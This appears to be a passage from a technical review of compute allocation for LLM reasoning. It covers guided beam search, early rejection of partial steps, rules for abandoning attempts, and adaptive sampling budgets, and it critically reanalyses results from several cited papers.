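| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

A search that keeps only the best prefix still picks A when all scores are too high by the same amount, but it picks C when only C's score is too high. A fixed cut-off of 0.25 should discard C, but either kind of error prevents this. A cut-off has the advantage that it can discard every path on a hopeless problem, whereas beam search always keeps a fixed number of paths.

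### Guided search against repeated sampling

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) tested beam search with two scorers. One was a value model trained on the final verdicts on 50 to 100 solutions per problem. The other was a process reward model trained on the step labels published with Math-Shepherd. The generators were 7-billion-parameter Mistral and DeepSeekMath models fine-tuned on GSM8K or MATH.

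The search held b partial solutions, generated eight possible next steps for each, and kept the best b of the 8b results. Yu and colleagues compared the search's b finished solutions with b independent samples on coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the b.

Guided search was ahead when each method produced one solution. The process reward model led by over 20 percentage points on GSM8K, but repeated sampling had overtaken it by the time each method had produced 16 solutions, and was about 5 points ahead at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook the value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. The next table gives the coverage of guided search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points, for DeepSeekMath.

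| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process model, 1 solution | Process model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, absent from training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

Guided search was therefore weakest on hard problems, where developers most want it to help. Generating more candidates per round while still keeping eight did not help either, and sometimes lowered coverage.

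The comparison favors guided search because it matches the number of finished solutions rather than tokens. A search that writes eight steps for each one it keeps uses roughly eight times as many tokens as independent sampling. With tokens matched, one guided solution would be compared with about eight independent ones, which could remove much of the early lead.

Coverage gives full credit if even one of 32 solutions is correct, which is fair when a proof checker or a test suite can identify that solution. A system without such a checker must still choose an answer, and Yu and colleagues describe coverage as an upper bound on its accuracy.

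### Errors at the selection stage

To find out where the searches failed, Yu and colleagues ran four rollouts from each candidate on GSM8K and 16 on MATH. They called a candidate valid if any of its rollouts reached the correct answer. They counted a selection stage as successful if the scorer kept at least one valid candidate when one was available.

They first examined a single stage with up to 256 possible first steps. With more candidates, more problems had a valid one, but the scorers' success rate rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. They then labelled every stage of full searches guided by the value model, with 64 candidates and eight survivors. Selection errors accounted for 77% to 89% of the unsolved problems. In the rest, the generator wrote no valid candidate at some step. Selection failed most often when only a small share of the candidates were valid.

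The definition of "valid" makes the scorers look more responsible for this than they are. With 16 rollouts, a prefix with a success probability of 0.05 counts as valid 56% of the time. With 256 candidates there are 4,096 rollouts, so even if every first step had a success probability of 0.001, at least one would appear valid on 98% of problems. No scorer could find that candidate, because it differs from the others only by luck. The coverage results don't depend on these labels, though, and they show the same weakness.

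A test of random selection gives more direct evidence against the scorers. Yu and colleagues drew eight candidates at random, with weights proportional to e^(score/T), instead of keeping the top eight. At T = 10, scores between 0 and 1 barely matter, because the best candidate's weight is at most 1.11 times the worst one's. This nearly random choice kept a valid candidate more often than the value model's top eight did, by 6.1 percentage points on MATH and 11.2 points on Level 5 problems absent from training.

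The top eight may often have been similar, so that one misjudgement removed every valid path. A random eight are more varied, and the test requires only one of them to be valid. Yu and colleagues measured coverage at individual selection stages and did not report it for a complete search with random selection.

They also finished every candidate once and scored the finished solution with the same value model. Selecting by that score alone raised the success rate by 1.7 points on MATH and 6.0 points on unseen Level 4 problems. The model's scores are evidently somewhat more accurate on finished solutions, but 64 completions per stage is a lot of computation for the gain.

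### Fewer selections over longer blocks

One response to compounding errors is to prune less often. Kaiwen Wang and colleagues limit solutions to 16,384 tokens and score them in blocks of 4,096, so each path is scored at most four times. With a 5% error rate per round, a single viable path would survive four rounds 81% of the time. They also prune less each time, keeping half of the candidates after each block, whereas Yu and colleagues kept an eighth.

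Their value model predicts the probabilities that a completion will be correct, incorrect, or incomplete because it reached the length limit. The score is the probability of "correct", but the other two probabilities could also be useful. A prefix rated 0.3 correct, 0.1 incorrect and 0.6 incomplete has the same score as one rated 0.3 correct, 0.6 incorrect and 0.1 incomplete, but only the first is likely to gain much from a higher limit. Without guidance, up to half of the 1.5-billion-parameter generator's solutions reached the limit.

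The table shows that generator's average accuracy on four contests with a budget of 256 generations. (The paper's abstract gives the budget for the best result as 64.)

| Scorer | Weighted vote over independent solutions | Search, then weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Three-class value model | 43.2% | 45.7% |
| Comparison model trained on the same data | 40.6% | 42.3% |
| Math-Shepherd | 41.2% | 41.6% |
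| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 39.8% | 40.2% |

Search with the value model gained 2.5 points, or three of the 120 problems. At least one of 256 independent solutions was correct on 63.9% of problems, so search did not achieve most of the possible improvement. Search with the two process reward models gained almost nothing.

When Kaiwen Wang and colleagues chose blocks at random and changed nothing else, accuracy was lower across the budgets they tested, which suggests that the value model's choices helped. They also varied the block size from 16 to 16,384 tokens and found 4,096 best. Errors adding up over many selections could explain why shorter blocks did worse, but a scorer also has very little to compare in a 16-token block.

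Guided search helped less consistently with a larger generator. Compared with an unweighted vote, it raised a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 59.6% to 61.0% but lowered its accuracy on AIME 2025 from 67.0% to 59.6%. The value model was trained on a 1.5-billion-parameter model's completions, and Kaiwen Wang and colleagues suspect that the larger model's text was too different from that training data.

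These results don't contradict the losses Yu and colleagues found. A vote can benefit when search concentrates on good paths, even if the search loses some rare correct answers that would have counted towards coverage. Token use also differs, since the block search generates about as many tokens as the independent solutions it is compared with.

One published example shows why comparing two blocks is easier than judging one against a fixed cutoff. A block based on a misreading of the problem set up the wrong equation and scored 0.337, while its competitor scored 0.999. The search correctly dropped the lower-scoring block, but a rule that abandoned only attempts scoring below 0.12 would have let it continue.

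### Rejecting a step after its first tokens

A search can also prune a candidate step before it is complete. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) score each candidate step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens. The search discards the low-scoring candidates, completes the others and then branches again.

The method assumes that the score at the end of the step, F, depends on the partial score, P, as

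F = g(P) + noise,

where g is an increasing function. Both scores come from the same process reward model, so F measures that model's later opinion and not whether the solution is correct. The correlation between the two was about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.9 after 64. This shows that the scorer rarely changes its rating, which could also be true of a scorer that is often wrong.

From this assumption, Cheshmi and colleagues derive a bound on the chance of rejecting the candidate that would have had the highest final score:

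Pr(rejecting the best) ≤ (N − 1) × e^(−Δ²/4σ²).

N is the number of candidates, σ is the size of the noise, and Δ is the smallest gap in expected partial score between the best candidate and any other. With 64 candidates, the bound falls below 5% only if Δ is at least 5.3σ. If Δ equals σ, the bound is 49, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The best two of 64 candidates usually have similar expected partial scores, so the bound will rarely be low enough to be useful.

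The experiments used two generators with 3 billion parameters. The next table compares ordinary beam search with rejection after 64 tokens, using the Math-Shepherd scorer.

| Test set | Generator | Candidates | Ordinary accuracy | With early rejection | Reduction in compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT-MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 37.1% | 32.6% | 5.5 times |
| SAT-MATH | Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 43.1% | 42.8% | 1.6 times |
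| SAT-MATH | Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 37.9% | 45.7% | 4.6 times |
| SAT-MATH | Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | 51.4% | 53.5% | 1.9 times |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 46.2% | 42.0% | 3.4 times |
| MATH500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 51.4% | 51.2% | 1.1 times |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 51.7% | 53.9% | 6.7 times |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | 58.8% | 59.3% | 2.0 times |

Cheshmi and colleagues summarize their results as a 1.4- to 9-fold reduction in compute with no loss of performance. That holds for the Qwen generator in this table, but the Llama generator lost more than four points with four candidates. Even with 64 candidates, its score on SAT-MATH fell from 45.6% to 39.5% when the scorer was smaller and rejection came after 128 tokens.

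The gains are harder to explain than the losses. With rejection after 128 tokens, the Qwen generator's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 58.8% to 66.1%. If a partial score is only a noisy estimate of the final score, selecting by it can't beat selecting by the final score unless the final score is a poor guide to correctness. Rejecting after 128 tokens also used less compute than rejecting after 32 in every setting, although each rejected candidate uses more. Cheshmi and colleagues attribute this to the surviving candidates being better, which would mean they need less text to finish.

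These experiments don't count how many rejected candidates would have led to correct solutions. Final accuracy is only an indirect measure of this, because the search may still solve the problem by another path. Running a few rollouts from a random sample of rejected prefixes would measure it.

### A rule for abandoning an attempt

A system working on a single attempt has no competing path to compare it with, but it can start again. Let a fresh attempt pass with probability q at a cost of C tokens. The current attempt passes with probability p and needs r more tokens. If the system keeps trying until an attempt passes, starting again now takes C/q tokens on average. Finishing the current attempt first takes

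r + (1 − p) × C/q,

because the system starts again only if this attempt fails. Finishing is therefore cheaper when p > q × r/C. If a fresh attempt passes with probability 0.3 and costs 10,000 tokens, an attempt with 4,000 tokens left is worth finishing above 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12. The tokens already spent don't enter the calculation.

Suppose the scorer gives the current attempt 0.25 when its true probability is 0.05. The system finishes the attempt and uses 35,667 tokens on average, whereas starting again would use 33,333, so the error wastes about 2,300 tokens. The opposite error, a score of 0.05 for a true probability of 0.25, wastes about 4,300. A score of 0.9 for a true probability of 0.25 wastes none, because both numbers are above the cut-off.

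Such errors matter more when they recur. Suppose that after 6,000 tokens, half of all attempts have a success probability of 0.55 and half have 0.05, so the overall probability is still 0.3. Abandoning the poor half reduces the average number of tokens per pass by 13%, from 33,333 to 29,091. A scorer that gives the good half 0.55 and the poor half 0.25 ranks every attempt correctly, but the system abandons nothing and the average stays at 33,333.

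The cut-off of 0.12 is a first approximation. In this example the system will also abandon poor fresh attempts, so a pass takes less compute and the cut-off rises to 0.14. The rule also assumes that the checker recognizes a pass, that r is known, and that the budget allows as many restarts as needed.

The fresh attempt's success probability usually has to be estimated too, perhaps by the same scorer. The errors cancel if both estimates are double the true values, but not if both are 0.2 too high. For example, if the true values are 0.05 for the current attempt and 0.3 for a fresh one, the estimates become 0.25 and 0.5. The cut-off becomes 0.2, so the system wrongly finishes the current attempt.

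If a scorer can't tell attempts at the same problem apart, the best estimate of p is q. The rule's cut-off is then below the estimate whenever the current attempt has less text left than a fresh one would need, so the system should finish it. Restarting could still help if some attempts get stuck and run much longer than a new one would.

### Hard problems and failing attempts

A score can predict failure well across problems without distinguishing successful from failed attempts at the same problem. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) examined a probe that reads a reasoning model's hidden state after four tokens. The test data contained 256 solutions by R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to each of 128 MATH problems. The probe's AUROC was 0.849 across problems, but 0.496, no better than chance, within the 22 problems that had enough passes and failures to compare.

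The probe mostly detected the problem's difficulty. A score that ignored the solution and used only the pass rate of the problem's other attempts had an AUROC of 0.981. The probe's within-problem result stayed at chance at all ten positions tested, up to 512 tokens. A new probe, trained after Bulut removed each problem's average hidden state, reached 0.556 at 32 tokens. Clearer signs of failure could appear later, since reasoning solutions often run to thousands of tokens.

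Bulut also compared continuing with restarting, using a different model with 3 billion parameters. Continuing had a higher pass rate in all nine cases with exactly matched budgets, by a median of 0.31, even though the restart received as many tokens as the prefix and its continuation combined. However, the comparison included only prefixes for which at least three-quarters of continuations had passed, so it shows that promising attempts are worth keeping but provides little evidence about the ones a system would want to abandon.

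*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 recorded runs of coding agents fixing software issues, covering four combinations of model and agent framework. Of the runs in the main collection still active at 20,000 tokens, 88% had already executed a test and a third had edited code. But simple counts of these actions gave a within-task AUROC of about 0.50, which is no better than chance.

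They then fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model on pairs of runs from the same task, one successful and one failed. This monitor also scored 0.50, with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.51, but it could read at most 4,096 tokens of each run, so a larger model with more context might do better. The action counts became slightly informative later, scoring 0.56 at 60,000 tokens, but by then only 23% of the runs were still going.

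To test stopping decisions, Srinivasan and colleagues replayed the recorded runs with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task. One policy stopped the runs that scored below the median at 20,000 tokens and replaced each with another recorded run on the same task. Another stopped the same number of runs at random. The table shows the share of tasks solved, with the figures for random stopping calculated from the reported differences.

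| Agent framework and model | Continue | Restart low scorers | Restart at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

Stopping a run gives up its chance of success for the chance that a replacement succeeds within the remaining 55,000 tokens. Continuing the original run was best in every row. It solved more tasks with fewer tokens on average in 216 of 224 combinations of setting, token limit, cut-off and restart policy.

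With both Qwen3.5 agents, restarting low-scoring runs beat restarting runs at random. Srinivasan and colleagues split the difference into a part due to choosing tasks and a part due to choosing among runs on the same task. The second part was between −0.11 and +0.24 points in all four settings. The advantage came from stopping runs on hard tasks, which were less likely to succeed anyway. A score like this may help decide how many attempts to give a problem, but it gives no reason to replace one attempt at that problem with another.

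### Stopping to answer

Many systems described as "early stopping" end a reasoning trace before its natural end and produce an answer from the prefix, which is how *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the term. Stopping this way depends on whether the answer available now is correct, while abandoning an attempt depends on whether it would eventually pass. For example, a half-finished solution can have a high chance of success but no usable answer yet.

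Common signals for deciding when to stop reasoning are unreliable. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) applied two stopping rules to complete traces from five models on five benchmarks. The first rule stops when the model's confidence in a trial answer exceeds 0.95, and 44% of the answers at its first stop were wrong. The second stops after three identical trial answers in a row, and 64% were wrong. On AIME problems, the error rates were 69% and 83%. Some of those traces would have ended with a wrong answer anyway, so these figures overstate the harm of stopping early.

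Probes trained to recognize when further reasoning is unnecessary can have a similar weakness. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) forces an answer at each stage of a trace, records when the answer last changes, and then trains such probes. An answer that has stopped changing may still be wrong, so the probe's output can't serve as a success probability.

### Limiting wrong abandonment

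A developer can limit how many attempts a system abandons that would have passed, even if its scores are not calibrated. Srinivasan and colleagues tested FailFast-RestartSmart, a system for coding agents, with a target of stopping at most 5% of the runs that would have succeeded, and it reduced token use by 14.6% to 20.4% across four agents. Wrong stops do less harm when the new run inherits the stopped run's code edits. With a looser target of 25%, one agent solved 71.8% of its tasks this way, compared with 66.8% when new runs started from nothing and 66.6% without the system.

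The conformal method used earlier for sampling budgets can set such a limit. For example, with 99 held-out attempts that passed when allowed to finish, the cut-off is the fifth-lowest of their scores. A new passing attempt then has at most a 5% chance of scoring below the cut-off, if the new attempts are exchangeable with the held-out ones.

Errors compound again when the system checks an attempt repeatedly. With ten checkpoints, each with its own 5% limit, the system would lose 40% of passing attempts if the errors were independent. A single cut-off avoids this if it is set using each held-out attempt's lowest score over all ten checkpoints.

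As with sampling budgets, the limit applies only on average, so the mistakes could all fall on the hardest problems. Mistakes can also make up a large share of the abandoned attempts, even if only 5% of passing attempts are abandoned. Suppose the system abandons 40% of the attempts that would fail and 5% of those that would pass. If 30% of all attempts would pass, about 5% of the abandoned ones are mistakes, but if 90% would pass, more than half are.

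A system in use can check how often it stops attempts that would have passed. To do this, it randomly selects one in 20 of the attempts it would have stopped and lets them run to the end. If 60 of these finish and none passes, the share of stopped attempts that would have passed is below 5%, with 95% confidence.

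## Trials and replays of adaptive sampling budgets

A system can also use scores to decide, before any attempt begins, how many attempts each problem should get. If the scores are true success probabilities, a short formula gives the number of samples needed for a chosen chance of success. In trials on MATH500, this formula used 36% to 77% fewer samples than a fixed budget of 64 with little loss of accuracy, but only after researchers had corrected the scores. A later replay of stored samples showed that when many problems share a budget and most are too hard for the generator, the formula allocates too many samples to those hard problems. Correcting the scores cannot fix this, because it happens even with the true pass rates.

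### From a probability to a number of samples

Park and colleagues call their adaptive sampling rule instance-adaptive scaling (IAS). It takes the score of the bare problem as p, the probability that one sample passes, and aims for a chance C of at least one pass. Since n independent samples all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, the target requires

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ C, or (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C.

Taking logarithms gives n log(1 − p) ≤ log(1 − C). Since log(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of samples is

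N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

The table shows the effect of a wrong score when C is 0.99 and each sample really passes with probability 0.2.

| Score | Samples | True chance of at least one pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 79% |
| 0.2 (correct) | 21 | 99.1% |
| 0.1 | 44 | 99.99% |

Adaptive sampling loses correct answers when scores are too high and wastes samples when they are too low. For a small success probability p, the number of samples N needed for a 99% chance of at least one success is about 4.6/p. A score twice the true probability therefore halves the budget, which raises the chance that every sample fails from 1% to 10%, the square root of 0.01. A score half the true probability doubles the budget but raises the chance of success by less than one percentage point.

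The formula also assumes that p is known. Suppose a problem is equally likely to have a success probability of 0 or 0.5. The formula gives 17 samples for the mean of 0.25, but no number of samples can raise the chance of success above 50%, and seven are enough to reach 49.6%.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* replaces the single p with the scorer's whole predicted distribution. It takes M evenly spaced quantiles p₁, …, p_M and finds the smallest N for which

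(1/M) Σ [1 − (1 − pₘ)ᴺ] ≥ C.

For the earlier mix of problems with p of 0.1 and 0.7, the mean gave a budget of 10 samples and the 10th percentile gave 44. Averaging the chance of a pass over the distribution gives 38, the smallest budget that meets the 99% target across both kinds of problem. Using the mean of p never gives a larger budget than this method, because each further increase in p adds less to the chance of a pass.

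However, averaging doesn't help with the problem whose success rate is equally likely to be 0 or 0.5. The rule wastes samples on it even though the prediction is exactly right, because the average never reaches 0.99 and the rule keeps sampling up to the maximum. With a maximum of 64, the last 57 samples raise the chance of at least one success only from 49.6% to 50%.

### Best-of-N trials

Park and colleagues set C to 0.99 and allowed at most 64 samples per problem. They used the 10th-percentile output of the refitted Qwen scorer to set the number of samples, then used the original scores to choose among them. The next table shows the accuracy on MATH500 and, in the last column, the average number of samples as a share of 64.

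| Generator | One sample | Best of 64 | IAS, raw scores | IAS, refitted scores | Samples used, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 47.6% | 22.8% | 46.2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 64.4% | 46.7% | 62.2% | 36% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 82.4% | 67.3% | 80.4% | 34% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 25% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 86.4% | 75.7% | 85.7% | 31% |
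| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 83.7% | 23% |

With raw scores, the rule drew about one sample per problem, so accuracy stayed at the level of a single attempt. It gave every generator the same budget because the raw scorer's only input was the problem. With refitted scores, it drew more samples for weaker generators, and about four times as many for the hardest MATH500 problems as for the easiest. Accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 points below best-of-64.

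None of the generators came close to the 99% target, because they were limited to 64 samples and the scorer sometimes chose the wrong one.

The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from giving samples to the right problems. The refitted scores led to many more samples than the raw ones, and more samples would have helped even if the system had spread them evenly. The fairest baseline would be a fixed budget equal to each rule's average, but the comparison includes only fixed budgets of 1 and 64.

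The same trial with Math-Shepherd suggests that the number of samples matters a great deal. Its raw scores led to about 5.5 samples per problem. Qwen-2.5-7B reached 84.4% accuracy with that many, compared with 83.5% at 6.7 samples after refitting and 84.6% with all 64. Refitting raised R1-Llama-8B's accuracy from 74.9% to 77.7%, but used about 20 samples per problem. Adaptive sampling can therefore work with raw scores in some cases. Math-Shepherd's were low enough on many problems to allow a few samples, and the first few samples bring most of the improvement.

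When a scorer ranks solutions poorly, a smaller budget can give higher accuracy. With ReasonEval as the scorer, Qwen-2.5-7B reached 81.3% accuracy at about five samples per problem but only 75.0% at 64. The extra samples included more wrong solutions that the scorer could rank first.

On AIME, the refitted Qwen scores saved at most 9% of the samples, and none for Llama-3.2-1B. The formula prescribes such small savings when success probabilities are this low. Park and colleagues acknowledge that giving the hardest problems the most samples may be "erring on the side of optimism", and mention declining to answer or passing the problem to a stronger model as alternatives.

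The AIME accuracy figures are too noisy to conclude much from. Llama-3.2-1B received 64 samples on every problem under both methods, yet it solved none of the 60 problems under one method and a single problem under the other. For R1-Qwen-7B, accuracy fell from 26.7% to 18.0% even though the rule still used 96% of the samples.

*Distributional Process Reward Models* tested its averaging rule at ten targets between 0.5 and 0.999. With raw Qwen scores, changing the target hardly changed the number of samples, and accuracy stayed flat. With corrected distributions, the number of samples and accuracy both rose smoothly with the target. R1-Qwen-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B came close to their best MATH500 accuracy with six samples per problem, about a tenth of the maximum.

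That curve shows that a developer can trade samples for accuracy by changing the target. It doesn't show that the samples went to the right problems, since accuracy would also rise if every problem received the same growing number. On AIME, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy stayed near zero at every setting. The paper cites this as evidence that the method recognizes unsolvable problems and avoids sampling them too much, but under the formula above, a problem whose success probability is near zero receives all 64 samples.

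### Adaptive beam search

Park and colleagues also applied the formula during beam search. Their ordinary search keeps eight prefixes and generates eight continuations of each. One adaptive version keeps fewer prefixes, and the other generates fewer continuations per prefix.

In the version that keeps fewer prefixes, the scorer ranks the prefixes and the system keeps the smallest number k that satisfies N(score of the kth prefix) ≤ 8k. If the top prefix scores 0.5, the formula gives seven samples, so that prefix's eight continuations are enough and the system discards the other prefixes. If the top two score 0.40 and 0.35, the first prefix alone isn't enough, because a score of 0.40 requires ten samples. The system keeps both, because a score of 0.35 requires 11 samples and the two prefixes have 16 continuations in total.

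The other version keeps all eight prefixes and uses their lowest score. If that score is 0.3, the formula gives 13 samples, so two continuations per prefix are enough.

The table shows accuracy on MATH500, with the share of the ordinary search's generations in brackets.

| Generator | Ordinary search | Fewer prefixes | Fewer continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.6% | 51.8% (90%) | 53.2% (99%) |
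| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.4% | 65.0% (53%) | 67.4% (67%) |
| R1-Llama-8B | 70.2% | 83.2% (36%) | 85.4% (40%) |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 80.6% | 78.4% (55%) | 81.0% (60%) |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 82.8% | 84.6% (33%) | 87.4% (37%) |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.8% | 85.4% (53%) | 85.6% (58%) |

For the four ordinary generators, sampling fewer continuations lowered scores by at most 1.2 points and sometimes raised them slightly. The two R1-distilled generators improved while using little more than a third of the generations. This may be because the Qwen scorer compares reasoning models' steps poorly, as described earlier, and has fewer chances to choose badly when it has fewer alternatives.

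To save time, Park and colleagues applied the search only every five steps, and they ran each experiment once. The formula also treats every continuation as a complete, independent attempt, although the search may discard it in a later round.

On AIME, the version with fewer prefixes used only 26% of the ordinary search's generations for Llama-3.1-8B. This saving is suspicious because the search can cut eight prefixes to two only if the second has a cautious score of at least 0.25, and this generator passes fewer than 3% of its attempts at these problems. Many prefixes must therefore have received scores that were far too high, even after refitting. The search still solved four of the 60 problems, while the ordinary search solved two, so the errors didn't lower accuracy in this single run.

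### Stopping when one solution is clearly ahead

The method Li and colleagues built on BetaPRM stops once one solution leads by more than the uncertainty margins, rather than calculating a budget from the success probability. Until then, it picks the runner-up with the highest optimistic score and looks for that solution's earliest step with a cautious score below a cut-off. It keeps the text before that step and writes new continuations from there. If no step scores that low, it cuts the solution at the most uncertain step.

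Li and colleagues compared this method with a fixed best-of-16 on four benchmarks of mathematics problems with images. They used one scorer built on InternVL2.5-8B and another on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens. Its accuracy was 0.7 to 2.0 points higher in all eight comparisons, and the gain on OlympiadBench was two problems.

Early stopping produced much of the benefit. When Li and colleagues removed it and kept the repairs, the savings shrank to between 6% and 18%, and accuracy never exceeded that of the fixed budget of 16. They suggest that the extra candidates made an imperfect scorer more likely to choose wrongly, which is consistent with the decline Cobbe and colleagues saw at large sample sizes.

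Li and colleagues also tried the method with a standard scorer, which has no separate measure of uncertainty. That version stops when the leading solution's score is far enough ahead, and rewrites the lowest-scoring step. It used 8% to 46% fewer tokens than the BetaPRM version, but its accuracy was 1.9 to 5.3 points lower. They conclude that one can't identify from a score alone where more computation would change the choice.

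Their own results offer a simpler explanation. BetaPRM was already the better scorer when both chose from 16 complete solutions. The standard scorer's adaptive version should therefore be compared with the same scorer's fixed best-of-16. For the InternVL scorer:

| Benchmark | Standard scorer, fixed 16 | Standard scorer, adaptive | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVision | 21.4% | 21.4% | 47% |
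| OlympiadBench | 11.3% | 14.7% | 54% |
| MathVerse | 42.8% | 43.0% | 40% |
| MathVista | 57.6% | 58.8% | 36% |

The Qwen version used 42% to 57% fewer tokens, and its accuracy ranged from 0.5 points lower to 0.7 points higher. The accuracy figures come from separate experiments, so small differences mean little, but the standard scorer seems to have lost almost no accuracy from adaptive sampling, and most of its disadvantage was present before adaptive sampling was used.

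A third version estimated uncertainty from the standard score μ alone, as √(μ(1 − μ)). BetaPRM had higher accuracy in all eight comparisons and used fewer tokens in seven. The two scorers were again trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of learned uncertainty.

### Sharing a budget among many problems

The IAS formula applies to one problem at a time, but a developer who runs a benchmark or trains a model usually has to divide a limited number of attempts among many problems. In *Learning How Hard to Think* (2024), Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to divide computation among inputs. *Give Up to Get More* reports their savings as 0% to 10% on a full set of chat requests and 25% to 40% on a subset that combined the most and least variable ones. The gain evidently depends on how much the inputs differ.

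*Give Up to Get More*, published in November 2026, is the main challenge to IAS. It starts from the value of one more attempt. After k attempts, a problem has been solved with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Another attempt raises this by

[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ⁺¹] − [1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = p(1 − p)ᵏ,

which is the chance that the first k attempts fail and the next one passes. This value is highest at p = 1/(k + 1). A second attempt is worth most at a success probability of 0.5, and a sixteenth at about 0.06. For an easy problem, earlier attempts have probably succeeded already. For a nearly hopeless one, the next attempt will probably fail too.

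Suppose three problems have success probabilities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01 per attempt and share 12 attempts. The best division gives each attempt to the problem where it most increases the chance of success.

| Division | p = 0.9 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.01 | Expected problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1.80 |
| IAS, with a maximum of 5 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1.87 |
| Best | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1.96 |

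At a target of 99%, IAS would need 2, 13 and 459 attempts on the three problems. To stay within the total budget, it has to cap each problem at five attempts, which takes attempts from the middle problem and uses them on the hardest one, which will almost certainly remain unsolved.

The general solution is easier to write with r = −ln(1 − p), so that k attempts all fail with probability e^(−rk). If attempts could be fractional, the gain from a little more effort would be re^(−rk). At the optimum, this gain equals the same value λ for every problem that receives any attempts, because otherwise moving effort from one problem to another would help. Solving re^(−rk) = λ gives

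k = ln(r/λ)/r if r is above λ, and 0 otherwise.

The number of attempts is zero for the hardest problems, rises to a peak at r = eλ, and falls for easier ones. A larger total budget lowers λ, which moves the peak towards harder problems. According to the paper, this solution is closely related to 1957 work on the theory of search.

Substituting this k into the failure probability shows that the optimal division solves each problem that receives attempts with probability 1 − λ/r, which is lower for harder problems. The problems that receive the most attempts have only a 63% chance of being solved. IAS instead aims for the same chance, such as 99%, on every problem, so it uses many attempts on the hardest ones.

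### IAS with true pass rates

*Give Up to Get More* measured the loss from this mismatch by replaying stored samples. Most of the data came from a public collection with 10,000 solutions per problem, generated by Pythia, Gemma and Llama-3 models. With that many samples, the share that pass is a very precise estimate of the success probability. The study gave each rule these shares, allowed an average of 16 attempts per problem with a minimum of one, and calculated how many problems each rule would solve.

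In the table, the attainable gain is how much the best division of attempts improves on an equal one. The last two columns show the share of that gain achieved by IAS with a 95% target, and by a rule that gives easy, medium and hard problems attempts in the ratio 21:30:45.

| Problems and generator | Mean pass rate | Attainable gain (points) | IAS | Three tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Pythia-1.4B | 1.3% | 8.4 | 0% | −34% |
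| MATH, Pythia-6.9B | 1.9% | 8.1 | 0% | −40% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-8B | 2.1% | 4.8 | 1% | 0% |
| CodeContests, Llama-3-70B | 7.4% | 6.0 | 2% | −16% |
| MATH, Gemma-2B | 9.3% | 7.4 | 13% | −34% |
| MATH, Llama-3-8B | 26.8% | 6.3 | 50% | 15% |
| MATH, Llama-3-70B | 47.9% | 7.6 | 74% | 32% |
| MATH (PRM800K samples) | 48.6% | 6.1 | 66% | 33% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3-8B | 76.8% | 1.9 | 93% | 28% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4o-mini | 93.1% | 0.2 | 102% | 12% |

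The 102% reflects a difference of less than 0.01 points. A result above 100% is possible because the comparison division allowed at most 256 attempts per problem, so it wasn't quite the true optimum.

IAS worked well on the easier sets but captured almost none of the gain on the hard ones. The loss comes from the formula that turns the true pass rate into a number of attempts. The formula was designed to calculate how many attempts one problem needs for a 99% chance of success. It does this correctly, but it doesn't account for whether those attempts would solve more problems elsewhere. No refit could recover the loss, because a true pass rate is already perfectly calibrated and separates easy problems from hard ones as well as any score can.

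By the same reasoning, someone who pays per attempt and has no fixed total budget should make another attempt only while p(1 − p)ᵏ times the value of a solved problem exceeds the attempt's cost. This rule does need calibrated values of p, so an accurate score is still useful once the rule fits the goal.

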